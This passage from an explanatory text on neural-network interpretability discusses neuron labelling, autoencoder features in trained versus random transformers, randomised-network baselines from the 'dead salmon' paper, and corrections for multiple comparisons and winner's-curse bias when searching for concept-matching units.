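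Conversely, a unit can matter causally but have a poor table, like the neuron that adds "John" to answers about both a password cracker and a Gospel. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. If someone tested the label "the name John" on the text so far, its activations on both questions would count as false. Cammarata found the same problem with a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it only used the preceding text. For units like these, a table of how the unit affects the model's output is more informative than a table of the text it fires on.

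Many weak units can also carry strong evidence of a concept together. Suppose 100 units each fire on 60% of concept cases and 40% of other cases, independently of one another. In a balanced set, each has a feature precision of only 0.6, too low to claim that any one of them represents the concept. But more than 50 are active in about 97% of concept cases and only about 2% of the others, so a later part of the network could detect the concept well by adding them up. Real units are seldom independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but this is one possible explanation for why Huang and colleagues found strong effects from groups of neurons and none from single ones.

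### Good labels on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption made so far, that a unit with a good table reflects something the network learned. Their paper, the study of random networks mentioned earlier, is now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and others had random embeddings too. In a control, every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so the network had no consistent information about which token it was.

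Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and then judged the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest model.

The features in the random and trained networks differed in a way that average label scores did not show. In the random networks, features tended to fire on one token or a few. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the trained networks, later layers had more features that fired on many different tokens, and some of these also had high label scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature fired using the entropy of its activations across tokens, which is low when one token accounts for nearly all of them.

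Even in a random network, a feature that fires on every "Stark" and nothing else would have a perfect contingency table for that word. The table would be correct, so filling in more cells can't reveal that the network never learned anything. In Harding's terms, the feature carries information, but the network has no learned task to use it for.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra. Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated random from trained one-layer models, and autoencoders on models of chess games found much more meaningful structure when the model was trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess are not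 necessarily rare, whereas language is made of rare, meaningful pieces even before a network processes it.

### Testing against a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should compare their results with what the same method finds in a randomised network.

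In the proposed test, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. If k of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three probes.

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Better at every layer | No layer significantly better |
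| Parts of speech, BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia 160M | Better, even from the embeddings alone | Significantly better by the final layers |

For places, a probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in location. That share fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly above the embedding result after the trained layers. Most of what the probe found was therefore available before the model did any processing.

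The sentiment probe did not beat random networks, but the test used only 1,000 sentences and the probe's advantage over the random networks rose in the later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference. Even if there is no difference, BERT's activations could still contain sentiment information, because a probe can learn a lot from whether a review contains "awful", and random layers preserve that information. Anyone claiming that the model computes sentiment needs the comparison with random networks, to show that the model's layers add something to the words. Someone who only wants to flag negative reviews can ignore that comparison, but needs good counts on realistic data.

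The paper answers several objections of this sort. One is that the failures belong to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. Another objection is that only usefulness on practical tasks counts. The paper accepts that usefulness matters, but argues that a score on a practical task can also be due to chance if nobody compares it with a baseline or estimates its uncertainty. It doesn't call for these tests in exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses.

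### The best of ten thousand units

The dead salmon's more ordinary lesson, that running many tests produces false positives, applies whenever someone searches a dictionary for a feature that matches a concept. If a researcher tests 4,096 unrelated features at the usual 5% level, about 205 will look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold here falls to a p-value of about 0.000012. The dead salmon paper demonstrated the problem on a random BERT model, where uncorrected tests linked parts of the activations to the sentiment of 300 film reviews. According to the paper, a correction should remove those weak correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out.

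Even when a search finds a real match, the winning unit's score can be too high, and for common concepts chance alone can produce a high score. Suppose 10,000 units are unrelated to a concept found in half of the texts, so each has a true feature precision of 0.5. A researcher reads 20 activations for each unit and picks the one with the most hits. There is an 87% chance that the winner has at least 18 hits, an apparent precision of 0.9 or more. On 20 new activations, it would get about 10. With 200 activations per unit, the winner's apparent precision would typically be about 0.64, still above the true value of 0.5.

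The simplest remedy is to choose the unit on one set of inputs and report its score on another. To test whether the search found anything, a researcher can shuffle the concept labels, search all the units again, and record the best score. Repeating this 100 times shows what best scores chance alone produces, and the formula above gives the p-value. The comparison has to be with the best unit from each shuffled search, because the real unit was the best of thousands and would too easily beat an average one. Running the same search on randomised networks gives a harder comparison, since their best units can have real information about individual words.
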